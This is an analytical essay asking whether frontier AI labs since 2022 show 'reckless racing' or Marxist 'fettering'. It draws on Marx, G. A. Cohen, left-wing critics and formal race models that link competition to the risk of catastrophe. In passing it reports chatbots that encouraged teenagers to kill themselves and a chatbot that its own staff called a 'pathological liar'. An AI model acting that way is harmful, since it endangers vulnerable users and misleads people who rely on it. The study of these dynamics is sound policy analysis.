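# Frontier AI labs since 2022: reckless racing or capitalist fettering?

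## What do "reckless racing" and "capitalist fettering" mean, and who argues for them?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014. OpenAI opened as a nonprofit in 2015, and several of its former staff left to set up Anthropic in 2021. The labs are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Training frontier models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so every lab depends on a rich parent company or outside investors. Their competition became public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and its rivals hurried to respond.

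Writers on the political left have offered two diagnoses of that contest. One is reckless racing, in which competition makes the labs build and release AI faster than is safe. They cut safety work to stay ahead of rivals, more than they would choose to if they could all slow down together. The other diagnosis, which comes from Karl Marx, is that private ownership of a technology ends up holding it back or keeping it from doing the good it could. Marx called this fettering. The two diagnoses are in tension because people who believe in racing want to slow the labs down, while people who believe in fettering think shareholders are already holding the technology back.

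### Marx's fetters

The concept of fettering relies on two terms. Productive forces are the tools, materials, knowledge and skills a society uses to produce things. In a bakery, they are the ovens, the flour, the recipes and the baker's skill. Relations of production are the arrangements that determine who owns and controls these forces. The same bakery might belong to the baker, to a cooperative of everyone who works there, or to a chain owned by outside shareholders. All three could bake the same bread, but they would differ in who decides how much to bake, who keeps the takings, and whether anyone buys a second oven.

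In AI, the productive forces are chips, data centres, training data, algorithms and the skill of a few thousand researchers. The relations of production are shares in the labs, investors' contracts and the legal rights that let a lab decide who may use its models.

Marx's famous statement of how productive forces and relations of production interact is a paragraph in his 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. Marx argues that people enter into relations of production that suit the stage their productive forces have reached. These relations work for a time, but at a certain point the forces come into conflict with them, or, in legal terms, with property relations. Relations that were once "forms of development" of those forces now "turn into their fetters", and an era of social revolution begins.

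Marx's historical model was the craft guild, to which he and Friedrich Engels compared private property in *The German Ideology*, a manuscript of the 1840s. Guilds in European towns limited who could practise a trade and how many workers a master could employ. Those rules had once protected skill and passed it on, but they became an obstacle when merchants learned to organise production on a larger scale. Marx and Engels thought private property had become as much of an obstacle to large industry as the guild had been to earlier manufacturers.

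The word "turn" in the 1859 sentence matters a good deal. Relations of production help the forces along first and hinder them later, so nobody can fairly quote Marx for the view that capitalism always slows technology down. He even attached a condition: no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces for which it has room. Taken strictly, this is awkward for anyone who wants to apply the preface to the frontier labs. A Marxist who looks at them and sees very fast progress could reasonably conclude that capitalism has plenty of life left. (A Marxist who dislikes that conclusion can reply that the money pouring into AI is capital with nowhere better to go.)

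The preface is also very short. In it, Marx states the general conclusion that guided his later studies, but he doesn't say how to measure a fetter. Fettering could mean that the productive forces stop growing, that they grow more slowly than they would under other owners, or that people put them to worse use than they could. Anyone testing the diagnosis has to decide which meaning to use.

### Fettering in the present

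The best-known recent revival came from the political theorists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams (2013), in *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*. They complained that the left had retreated into localism and protest, and wanted it to take up advanced technology instead. They wrote that capitalism has begun to constrain the productive forces of technology, or at least to direct them towards "needlessly narrow ends".

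Their evidence for the constraint is patent wars and the monopolising of ideas, which fit Marx's sentence more exactly than the rest of their case. A patent is a property right that lets its owner stop other people from using a technique they already understand. If a phone maker leaves out a feature because a competitor would sue, a relation of production has literally held back a productive force.

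The evidence that technology is directed toward narrow ends is looser. Srnicek and Williams recall that the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast a three-hour working day in 1930, and observe that work has instead spread into the rest of life. They say people got "marginally better consumer gadgetry" instead of space travel. These complaints are about how a society uses its technology, and they could hold even if the technology were improving quickly.

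Srnicek and Williams took care to separate themselves from Nick Land, a philosopher who had celebrated capitalism as a process that would eventually discard human beings in favour of machine intelligence. Land, they wrote, "confuses speed with acceleration". A society may move very fast within fixed limits set by capitalism, whereas what they call acceleration would include finding out where else it could go. Because of this distinction, fast progress at the labs would not on its own prove them wrong. But it also gives some reason to suspect their theory, since slow progress in gadgets counts for it while fast progress in models does not count against it. Their claim that capitalism directs technology toward narrow ends is a better test, because an outsider can look at what a technology does and for whom.

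The manifesto dates from 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and DeepMind was a small independent start-up. Its remark about gadgetry has aged badly. Srnicek and Williams noticed that automation was spreading into "intellectual labour", but they took this as a sign of a system in crisis and did not foresee companies whose whole business would be such automation. Their manifesto therefore offers a theory that one can apply to the frontier labs, but no evidence about them.

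Leigh Phillips, a science writer, has put forward a simpler version of the argument, partly in work with the geographer Matt Huber. He argues that firms build only what is profitable, so many useful things go unbuilt even when engineers know how to make them. For example, a new antibiotic earns little for its maker, even if it saves many lives, because patients take it for only a week or two and doctors hold it in reserve for as long as they can. The argument doesn't depend on patent wars or general stagnation, and it allows for very rapid progress wherever customers will pay. Huber and Phillips made it mainly against other socialists, in disputes over climate and economic growth, and they were not writing about AI labs.

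So none of these writers based their case for fettering on the labs' conduct. The case for racing, by contrast, began as reporting.

### The racing argument

Freelance journalist Garrison Lovely wrote *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024), a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin that ends with the words "capitalism versus humanity". He writes in *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that he spent five months on the story and interviewed or corresponded with three dozen people.

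The argument starts from an oddity. Many of the people who build advanced AI think it might end in catastrophe. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, nearly half put the chance of human extinction, or of some similarly permanent loss of power, at 10 percent or more. Why would anyone go on building it? Lovely's answer is that the gains and the risks land on different people. A firm that gets ahead keeps the profit, while the whole world carries the danger. (Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and pollution is the usual example.)

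Labs then can't hold back because they are competing with each other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told an interviewer that "cutting corners on safety" is largely what drives AI development, and that he doubts intentions matter much under such intense competitive pressure. This is a stronger claim than an accusation of greed, because it would apply even to a lab whose founders cared nothing for money. Lovely quotes a developer at a leading lab who says that the leaders expect AI to make money obsolete and seek profit mostly so that they can raise funds, but that the investors who supply those funds then press for profit in earnest.

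His best piece of evidence is Google's chatbot Bard. After Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine Bing, Google declared a "code red", decided to accept more risk, and rushed Bard out despite objections from staff, some of whom had called it a "pathological liar" in internal discussions. The episode fits the racing claim because Google lowered its own standard after a rival's release.

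The essay's other evidence is weaker. Lovely compares more than $600 billion of corporate investment in AI between 2020 and 2022 with an estimate of four hundred full-time AI safety researchers in September 2022. The gap could come from indifference to safety. It reflects racing only if the labs would have done more safety work had their competitors agreed to do the same. An anonymous Google researcher told Lovely that big companies in a rush for market share treat safety as "a kind of silly distraction". This is closer to evidence of racing, but it is one person's impression.

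Lovely's book *Obsolete* (2026) extends the argument. He proposes thinking of AGI as a machine that produces labour rather than as a new kind of mind. Owners have always been able to replace some workers with equipment, as when tractors replaced scythes, but they still needed people to do the rest of the work. The labs want to remove that limit. This is nearly the reverse of fettering as Marx's preface describes it, where ownership holds back what people could produce. Lovely sees people as the last thing holding back the owners, who are spending unprecedented sums to remove that obstacle.

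The book also makes a sharper version of the racing claim. Specialists use "alignment" for the task of getting an AI system to do what its makers want, and sometimes for the further task of wanting the right things. In *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, Lovely adds an economic layer to the problem, arguing that unregulated competitors will do "whatever amount of alignment helps them compete best". That is a better hypothesis than "the labs neglect safety", since the labs plainly do some safety work. A chatbot that insults customers or leaks their files loses business, so competition gives labs a reason to fix it. Lovely's claim implies that labs do the safety work customers notice and skimp on the work that protects people who aren't customers. He also adds a geopolitical layer, in which fear of foreign adversaries drives its own race to the bottom.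 That layer has little to do with shareholders, which raises the question of how much capitalism is to blame.

In the same announcement, he writes that he first looked for moderate proposals that would not get him dismissed as naive, but came to think that the only adequate answer was to stop. The Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which he credits with changing Ronald Reagan's position on arms control, persuaded him that stopping was possible.

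Yet he also thinks highly of the technology. He considers deep learning, the method behind current AI, incredible but "pointed at the wrong things by the wrong people for the wrong reasons". The stated aim of AI Reform, a website tied to the book, is to work towards the AI that the industry sells but doesn't make. This is very close to what Srnicek and Williams meant by needlessly narrow ends. He is the most prominent left-wing proponent of the racing argument, but he also accepts a good part of the fettering diagnosis.

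The idea of racing also has Marxist roots. In the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, Marx and Engels wrote that the bourgeoisie cannot exist without constantly revolutionising the instruments of production. Marx later explained the mechanism in the first volume of *Capital*. A manufacturer who finds a cheaper method can undercut competitors and still make more on each item than they do. The advantage lasts only until competitors copy the method, which they must do to stay in business. Then the price falls, the extra profit disappears, and the search for the next method begins. This happens even if no manufacturer is greedy or enjoys competing. Srnicek and Williams assume the same mechanism when they write that competition between capitalists sets off technological development, followed by social dislocation.

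Marx's account lacks the recklessness. His manufacturers compete to lower their costs, and the harm falls on workers and slower rivals. Lovely's argument also requires a product that may injure people who neither make it nor buy it. With that addition, racing describes the period in the first half of Marx's sentence, when relations of production are still "forms of development", though people who make the racing argument doubt that the development is welcome.

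### How the left received it

Christopher Webb reviewed Lovely's book for Jacobin in September 2026, in *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* He concedes that its central charge, that a tiny group of people is trying to make everyone else obsolete, might sound tendentious or even paranoid, but points out that the companies have been candid about this, including in OpenAI's charter. Lovely sorts the AI debate into three camps. Worriers expect AGI and fear it, accelerationists expect it and want it sooner, and critics doubt it is possible and regard most of the talk as hype. Webb finds that Lovely dismantles many of their arguments, in most cases very successfully. Lovely then presents himself as a "reformer", who sees current harms and future catastrophes as symptoms of the same competitive pressure, concentrated power and lack of accountability.

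Most of the accelerationists in this scheme are not readers of Srnicek and Williams. The best known is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has written that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. He also believes the technology is being held back, but he blames regulators and their sympathisers, and he believes private owners would free it. His view resembles the Marxist idea of fettering only in the wish for speed.

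Some critics who share Lovely's opponents are more hostile to the racing story. Brian Merchant writes Blood in the Machine, a newsletter sharply critical of the technology industry. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) states flatly that AI will not exterminate the human race. He adds that what the big companies are really doing is bad enough, and that the idea of extinction may help the movement against them. Several AI ethics researchers told Lovely for his 2024 essay that talk of extinction exaggerates what the products can do and distracts from discrimination, surveillance and attacks on the working poor.

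This objection removes the most dramatic reason to care about the racing claim, but a narrower version of the claim survives, since a company can rush out a product that harms its users without endangering the species. Webb mentions the well-reported cases of chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. If competition led a lab to shorten the testing that would have caught such behaviour, that would be reckless racing by the definition above, whatever one believes about extinction.

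A larger group on the left would reject both diagnoses because it doubts that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous or valuable. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects examples of this view. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna titled their 2025 book *The AI Con*. The Nation, The New Republic, the New York Review of Books and N+1 have all published versions of the argument that language models merely predict the next word and so cannot amount to much. This argument is wrong. In the autumn of 2025 N+1 announced that the technology's progress was already slowing and would stall, but Transformer points out that within weeks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a markedly stronger model. Racing and fettering are minority positions on the left because both accept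 that AI is a real productive force.

### Writers who reject the choice

Some Marxists accept that AI is powerful but think the dispute rests on a mistake. They argue that both diagnoses treat technology as equipment that develops along a single path, and differ on whether its owners are developing it too fast or too slowly. They call this way of thinking productivism, the belief that growth in the productive forces is progress in itself and that a better-governed society could simply take over the machines.

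Michael Pröbsting, a socialist activist, attacks a crude reading of the 1859 preface in *AI, Marxism & productive forces* (Links, 2023). In this reading, the productive forces are always revolutionary and the relations of production always conservative, so ownership can affect only the pace of technology. He finds it in a 1938 essay by Stalin and in recent books that welcome automation as the way out of capitalism, including a later one by Srnicek and Williams. In response, he quotes the Japanese philosopher Kohei Saito, who argues that this tradition fetishizes productive forces that capitalism has already shaped in its own image. He also quotes Fred Magdoff and John Bellamy Foster, who argue that capitalism systematically favors technologies that increase profits, including very dirty ones, as long as somebody else bears the cost.

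Pröbsting compares this to a plant in a box, which cannot keep growing upwards and so stops, dies back or grows sideways. The usual talk of fetters leaves out the sideways growth. Marx and Engels had allowed for it in *The German Ideology*, where they wrote that under private property the productive forces receive "a one-sided development only" and become destructive forces for the majority. Pröbsting thinks AI is the latest example, and he cites the 2023 statement in which leading AI researchers ranked the risk of extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

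Pröbsting says little about AI specifically in the essay. He moves from bioweapons and nuclear waste to language models in a couple of sentences, and never explains how private ownership made these models dangerous in a way that other ownership would not have. The essay is still useful for its claim that capitalist property both hinders technology (long-lasting light bulbs are among his examples) and makes it hazardous. He sees these as a single distortion, so evidence of racing at one lab need not contradict evidence of fettering at another.

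His charge against Srnicek and Williams is only partly fair. They do say that the material platform of the present economy needs repurposing "towards common ends", as if the technology would work equally well for whoever controlled it. But they also say that much of this platform is biased towards capitalist social relations, and that technology and society shape each other.

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the internet industry since *The Net Delusion*, takes the objection further in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*. He argues that socialists have treated technology as a "neutral kit" to drop into better institutions once these exist. His main target is Aaron Benanav's proposal for an economy in which democratic investment boards would weigh several goals, such as ecological limits, free time and the quality of work, instead of profit alone. Morozov replies that even in this plan politics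 sets the goals and technology carries them out, whereas AI also shapes the goals. Chatting with bots became part of everyday life without a vote, and people form their ideas about authorship, teaching or intimacy partly by using these systems. On his account, a board would therefore have no settled set of values outside the technology by which to steer it.

Morozov leans on older studies of work to argue that owners choose the direction of technology as well as its speed. The strongest is by the historian David Noble, who found that when industry had several possible ways to automate production, it repeatedly chose those that gave owners control by moving knowledge from the shop floor to management, even when other methods were more efficient. This bears on both sides of the original dispute, because the owners did not slow automation down and competition did not force them into the most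 productive version of it.

Morozov reads language models in the same way. Companies trained them on cheaply scraped text, tuned them to sound fluent, and charge for access by usage. As product decisions, they also built closed, all-purpose models in distant data centres and gave them a chat window, which makes a model feel like a companion rather than a library. He borrows from the philosopher Bolívar Echeverría the idea that every technology has many possible uses and capitalism develops the profitable ones. City governments, for example, might run open models trained on public documents, under rules that residents set. Artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages.

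In a sense this is another fettering claim, about paths nobody took, and it is much harder to check than a claim about speed. Noble could compare the machines firms adopted with those they had passed over, but Morozov himself says we cannot know in advance what language models might have become under other conditions. He proposes municipal and cooperative projects as experiments, but names none already running whose results could be compared with those of the frontier labs.

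## What evidence would tell the two diagnoses apart?

Morozov's difficulty affects every claim about fetters, since nobody can observe language models under owners they never had. Anyone who makes such a claim has to say which comparison they mean. The philosopher G. A. Cohen spent much of his career on this problem. His book *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) defended the idea that societies change their property relations to suit their productive forces, and his later *History, Labour and Freedom* asked what fettering must mean for that idea to be plausible. The philosopher Joshua Cohen explains and criticises G. A. Cohen's answer in *Minimalist Historical Materialism*.

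### Three meanings of a fetter

The most literal meaning of fettering is absolute stagnation, where the productive forces stop improving. G. A. Cohen rejects this meaning because he wants one that makes it believable both that class societies eventually fetter their productive forces and that people then replace the relations responsible. Absolute stagnation makes the first claim hard to believe because, as Joshua Cohen notes, even a rigid class society will probably keep improving its methods a little. It would also make the fettering diagnosis of AI trivial, because a single better model would refute it.

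G. A. Cohen's replacement definition is relative. Productive forces are fettered if they do less well than they would under other relations of production. Suppose a bakery's workers produce 2 percent more bread per hour each year, but would produce 3 percent more if they owned the bakery. This is development fettering, because the bakery's ownership slows its improvement even though its methods get better every year.

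Use fettering concerns how people use the capacity they already have. A bakery with ovens for a thousand loaves might bake only six hundred, because extra loaves would lower the price, while people nearby go hungry. This could happen even if the ovens were the best in the world and improving every year.

In his lecture notes *Critiques & reconstructions of classical historical materialism* (2011), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright recommended moving from development fettering to use fettering. He was responding to the criticism that there is no general reason why every kind of class society should fetter its productive forces, though there may be a good argument about a particular kind. Use fettering is the easiest version to defend for capitalism. Competing firms have an obvious motive to improve their methods, but much less to apply them for people who can't pay, as with the antibiotics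 Phillips describes.

The retreat to use fettering leaves a theory that predicts less. Unlike development fettering, use fettering is compatible with any growth rate. It also gives less reason to expect political change, since people rarely revolt over a use of technology they have never seen. Wright accepts a similar limit in his notes. Even where relations fetter the forces, there may be nobody able to change those relations, so he replaces a theory of where history is heading with a theory of where it could go.

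Chibber (2011), in *What Is Living and What Is Dead in the Marxist Theory*, argues that attempts by Wright and his colleagues to rescue G. A. Cohen's theory of history largely fail. Even if he is right, a test of the labs can still use Cohen's categories, because it doesn't depend on the theory's forecast that capitalism will give way. Neither Cohen nor Wright applied these categories to AI labs, so any faults in the application are this report's.

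### Why competition favours output

G. A. Cohen also had an argument about what capitalism does with its growing powers, which the political philosopher Bertram (2024) reconstructs in *G.A. Cohen on the output bias*. When a firm learns to make the same goods with less work, it can either shorten the working day or make more goods. A bakery whose new oven doubles output per hour could send everyone home at noon. But if a rival with the same oven keeps its staff until evening, the rival will have twice as much bread to sell and can cut its prices. Competition therefore pushes both bakeries to make more bread, and Cohen thought it does so whatever their directors want.

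He accepts that this bias was useful when people were short of nearly everything. But he objects that capitalism, which "brings society to the threshold of abundance and locks the door," cannot change course once they have enough.

This is a claim about use fettering, since the productive forces grow quickly but people get more goods when more free time would do them more good. Yet the mechanism is the same as in the racing story. Safety work at a lab is like the free afternoon at the bakery. It takes staff and chips that could have gone into the next model, and a lab that devotes much more to it than its rivals do may fall behind. A Marxist who accepts the argument should expect the labs to grow too fast in the wrong direction rather than stagnate.

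The remedy is similar too. G. A. Cohen observed that a legal limit on working hours need not hurt any firm's competitive position if it applies to all of them. People who want a common limit on AI development make the same argument.

Bertram argues that the bias comes more from the market than from private ownership. Worker-owned firms would face much the same pressure if they had to compete with one another. G. A. Cohen came to believe late in life that a complex economy needs markets, but he never revised the argument. So if the labs are cutting corners because of competition, that is evidence against markets in AI more than against shareholders. Bertram also notes that unions and social-democratic governments won large cuts in working hours in some market economies. Politics can resist the pressure, and a lab that resists it for a while does not prove that the pressure is absent.

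### A simple model of the race

Of the two diagnoses, only the racing one has a mathematical model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented it in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which they wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when few people expected a commercial race soon.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

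A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score. If μ is 10, the teams usually differ in skill by more than one point, so recklessness seldom changes the winner, but if μ is 0.1, recklessness almost entirely determines who wins.

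Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (A research group can know its budget and staff exactly and still have no idea how hard AI will be to build.) All the teams then face the same decision. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, they all choose the same safety level, s. To find s, consider a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

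The cut raises the team's score by ε, which changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε. The team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, so the chance of this is ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of the rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s whoever wins, and when it works the team gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/μ.

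The cut also has a cost. The team would have won one time in n anyway, and on those occasions the cut makes disaster more likely by ε. That costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

Since s can't exceed 1, equilibrium safety is the smaller of 1 and μ/(ne), which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 1/2 and run a 1/2 risk of disaster, while five teams choose s = 1/5 and run a 4/5 risk. In both cases, every team would do better if all agreed to full safety. With two teams, each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would rise from 1/4 to 1/2. With five, each team's expected payoff would rise from 1/25 to 1/5. This behaviour is therefore reckless racing in the sense defined earlier.

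In this model, knowing more about capabilities increases the risk, which Armstrong and colleagues call the curse of too much information. If each team knows its own capability, or if everyone knows everyone's, the risk at the same settings rises to 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions, while a leader without that information doesn't know it needs to.

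The model has several acknowledged simplifications. Real teams may dislike some rivals more than others, have imprecise information, and react to each other over time instead of choosing once. Other omissions matter more for the frontier labs. In the model, teams have no customers who might leave after a faulty product, and precautions never improve a product, although in practice a chatbot that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. The model also leaves out investors, so its results don't depend on who owns the teams.

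The payoffs also make disaster surprisingly mild, since at e = 1 a team regards the end of the world as no worse than coming second. Suppose a disaster is worth −1 instead of 0. The expected loss from cutting safety then doubles to 2ε/n, because a team that would have had 1 now gets −1. The gain from winning doesn't change, since a disaster is equally bad whoever causes it. Safety becomes 2μ/(ne), capped at 1. With the earlier numbers, two teams now take full precautions, so the bleak result for two teams depended on how little they minded a disaster. Five teams still run a risk of 3/5.

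### Races that can slow down

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explore the same change in a model of two governments that can either race to build superintelligence or pause. Here a catastrophe can be worse than losing the race. In some cases both governments race, and in others both pause. There are also cases in which each would pause if it trusted the other to do so, and cases in which the leader pauses while the weaker side keeps racing, hoping to overtake it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the premise more directly, arguing that countries may overrate the rewards of racing and that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race.

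*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), makes the most useful change for firms. In its model, two firms can change how fast they advance their capabilities at any time, and each can see what the other has done. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and there is no risk otherwise. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

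The result depends on the effective hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's measure of how dangerous racing is. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh study keeps them level with safety forever. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent mutual racing is not an equilibrium, but pacing, in which the firms advance no faster than safety does, is. Between these cutoffs, either can happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

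In the middle range, both firms would earn more if they both paced, but a firm that slows down alone may lose by it. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader whose rival never slows down has no reason to slow down either, though the difference is tiny. On the scale Fudenberg and Koh use, the leader earns 0.3396 if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 if it keeps racing.

To prove the racing diagnosis, a critic has to show not only fast releases and thin testing but also that the labs would slow down if their rivals did. Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer racing to pacing, and they would still prefer it if they could sign a binding agreement. The public may suffer from that choice, but competition is not forcing it on the firms, so the label "reckless racing" does not fit.

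Some lab leaders say they would. Fudenberg and Koh note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for the industry to pace the frontier, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Taken at face value, these statements put the labs in the middle range. But it's easy to praise an agreement you don't expect to happen, so what the labs do when a rival slows down will be better evidence.

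Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion about information. A firm that can develop a model in secret before deploying it can build a lead before its rival responds. In part of the middle range, pacing survives only if this period of secrecy is short. Armstrong's teams choose once, so the sight of a close rival can only frighten them, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep responding to one another and can punish anyone who breaks a truce, provided they find out in time. The frontier labs release several models a year and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is nearer to their situation.

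In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the number of competitors exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. An executive can therefore warn about extinction and ask for regulation while spending billions on the next model, without contradiction, so such warnings fit the racing diagnosis and aren't evidence of restraint.

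The economist Gan (2026) takes property into account in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He models three labs during a takeoff, the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and each counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. In his main example, the racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they set a common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario and fitted the contest to an assumed racing speed.

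He then supposes that every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research moves all of them forward together, so each has to take into account all the danger its research adds. The labs slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In Marx's terms, private ownership of the findings had been speeding up the productive forces rather than fettering them.

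But a believer in development fettering doesn't have to accept this. Gan assumes that the shared frontier advances with the labs' average research effort, so three labs that pool their findings move no faster than one lab working alone, if each lab makes the same effort. The Marxist case for pooling is that the labs would stop duplicating work and could build on one another's discoveries. Since the model leaves out that gain, it can't show that the gain is too small to matter.

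### What each diagnosis predicts

The table applies the definitions to seven kinds of conduct. The weights it mentions are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

| Conduct | Reckless racing | Development fettering | Use fettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release timing | Labs bring releases forward and shorten tests when a rival launches or is about to | Labs sit on finished improvements to protect products they already sell | No prediction about dates |
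| Safety commitments | Labs weaken costly promises once rivals move ahead | Labs favour rules that keep new competitors out | Labs keep the promises that matter to paying customers |
| Departures of safety staff | Staff complain of haste and of rivals setting the schedule | Researchers leave because owners stop promising work | Staff complain about whom the models serve |
| Corporate restructuring | Labs trade control for the money they need to keep up | Investors use their control to cut research that pays off slowly | Investors use their control to favour the most profitable markets |
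| Capital expenditure | Labs match rivals' spending even when returns look poor | Labs build less capacity than other owners would with the same resources | Labs build plenty of capacity and reserve it for those who pay most |
| Licence terms | Labs close their weights to keep a lead, or open them to weaken the leader | Licences stop outsiders from improving the models | Licences or prices shut out safe uses that would cost the lab little |
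| Withheld models | Labs rarely withhold models, and stop when a rival releases something similar | Labs shelve models and stop building on them | Labs keep back safe models because sharing them wouldn't pay |

Some rows are much better tests than others. Racing makes a definite prediction about the timing of releases, because in a race labs change their behaviour in response to a rival. It predicts very little about licence terms, since a lab in the lead and a lab trying to catch up have opposite interests in secrecy. Use fettering predicts a lot about licence terms but nothing about release dates.

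The row on safety commitments needs care because Lovely's version of racing also implies that labs will do the safety work their customers notice and skimp on the rest. Finding that pattern would therefore not distinguish his view from use fettering. A rise in safety spending would not show that the race had ended, either. In Gan's model, when every lab must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the labs raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, at the expense of their customers. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent even though the labs race harder.

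Conduct that both diagnoses predict equally well cannot help a reader choose between them. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader considers three views equally likely: the labs are racing recklessly, their owners are fettering development, or the labs are behaving like any fast-growing company. Then a lab hands more control to its investors, which had an 80 percent chance of happening under racing, 80 percent under fettering and 40 percent at an ordinary company. The probability of racing rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4), or 40 percent. Fettering also rises to 40 percent, and the ordinary-company view falls to 20 percent. Both diagnoses have become more likely, but they are still equally likely. A reader who had considered only one of them would have taken the news as confirming it.

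Now suppose the lab cuts a month of planned testing to a week just after a rival's launch, and that this had a 60 percent chance under racing and 15 percent under each of the other views. Racing rises to about 73 percent, while fettering falls to 18 and the ordinary-company view to 9. Racing gains on fettering because the cut was more likely under racing. If it had also had a 60 percent chance under fettering, the two diagnoses would still be level.

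### When both diagnoses are true

Both diagnoses could be right, although the calculations above treat them as alternatives. A lab might launch a new model every three months and test each one less than its own engineers would like, because a rival is close behind. The same lab might charge more than hospitals in poor countries can afford, although serving them would cost it little. It would be racing in development and fettering use, and evidence that it rushes its models out would not justify its prices.

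Even development fettering does not strictly contradict racing. The labs could be moving faster than they would if they could agree to slow down, but still more slowly than other owners would. Suppose the labs raise AI capability by 10 points a year. They would settle for 6 if they could trust each other, while a public consortium that pooled their chips and findings could manage 14 just as safely.

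The speed of progress rules out absolute stagnation, but on its own it settles less than either side tends to assume. Evidence for racing has to show that labs would hold back if others did, and evidence for development fettering has to show that different owners could have done more with the same people and chips. Nobody has run a public laboratory on OpenAI's scale that could provide the second comparison, so development fettering starts with weaker evidence.

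Another difficulty comes from G. A. Cohen's attempt to define fettering precisely. In one formulation, the productive forces are fettered when the path of output over time is lower than it could be. He suggests that the best measure of output may be a broad notion of the standard of living rather than national income. His reason is that someone might think capitalism develops the productive forces faster than socialism and still prefer socialism for the way it would use them, a position that makes no sense if national income is the only measure. Joshua Cohen notes that G. A. Cohen neither fully endorses nor rejects the broader measure.

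If fettering means a lower standard of living in the long run, a race that ends in disaster counts as fettering too, because any survivors would live worse than they would have under more careful owners. A lab can then be guilty of fettering whether it holds a model back or rushes it out. Pröbsting would accept this, since he already treats the hindrances and the hazards as one distortion. But a diagnosis that fits both kinds of conduct can't help anyone choose between slowing the labs down and removing constraints on them.

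Joshua Cohen complains that the broad measure is also too vague. It doesn't settle whether a person who works longer hours for more pay has a higher standard of living, or whether to compare societies by their average, their total or how the poorest live. It also leaves open how to treat risk. Suppose racing offers a 90 percent chance of a standard of living of 200 and a 10 percent chance of zero, while slower owners would deliver 150 for certain. Racing has the higher average, 180, so it isn't fettering by that measure, but it is if judged by the worst outcome. A defender of the thesis who picks the measure after seeing the result can never be proved wrong. Fixing the measure in advance would make the thesis refutable in principle, but a few years of lab conduct still could not refute it, because nobody yet knows how the long run turns out.

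A narrower standard, more useful for judging the labs, counts conduct as fettering only if someone can name a particular improvement or use that the owners blocked, and show that people had the means to carry it out and that it would have been acceptably safe. Harm caused by haste then counts towards racing alone. This gives up part of what Marx and Engels meant when they wrote of productive forces turning destructive, but it keeps the two diagnoses distinct enough to test. By this standard, a lab is fettering if it keeps a harmless model private because a cheap release would undercut a product it already sells, but not if it keeps a model private because the model could help people build weapons.

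## Has competition decided when models were released and how long they were tested?

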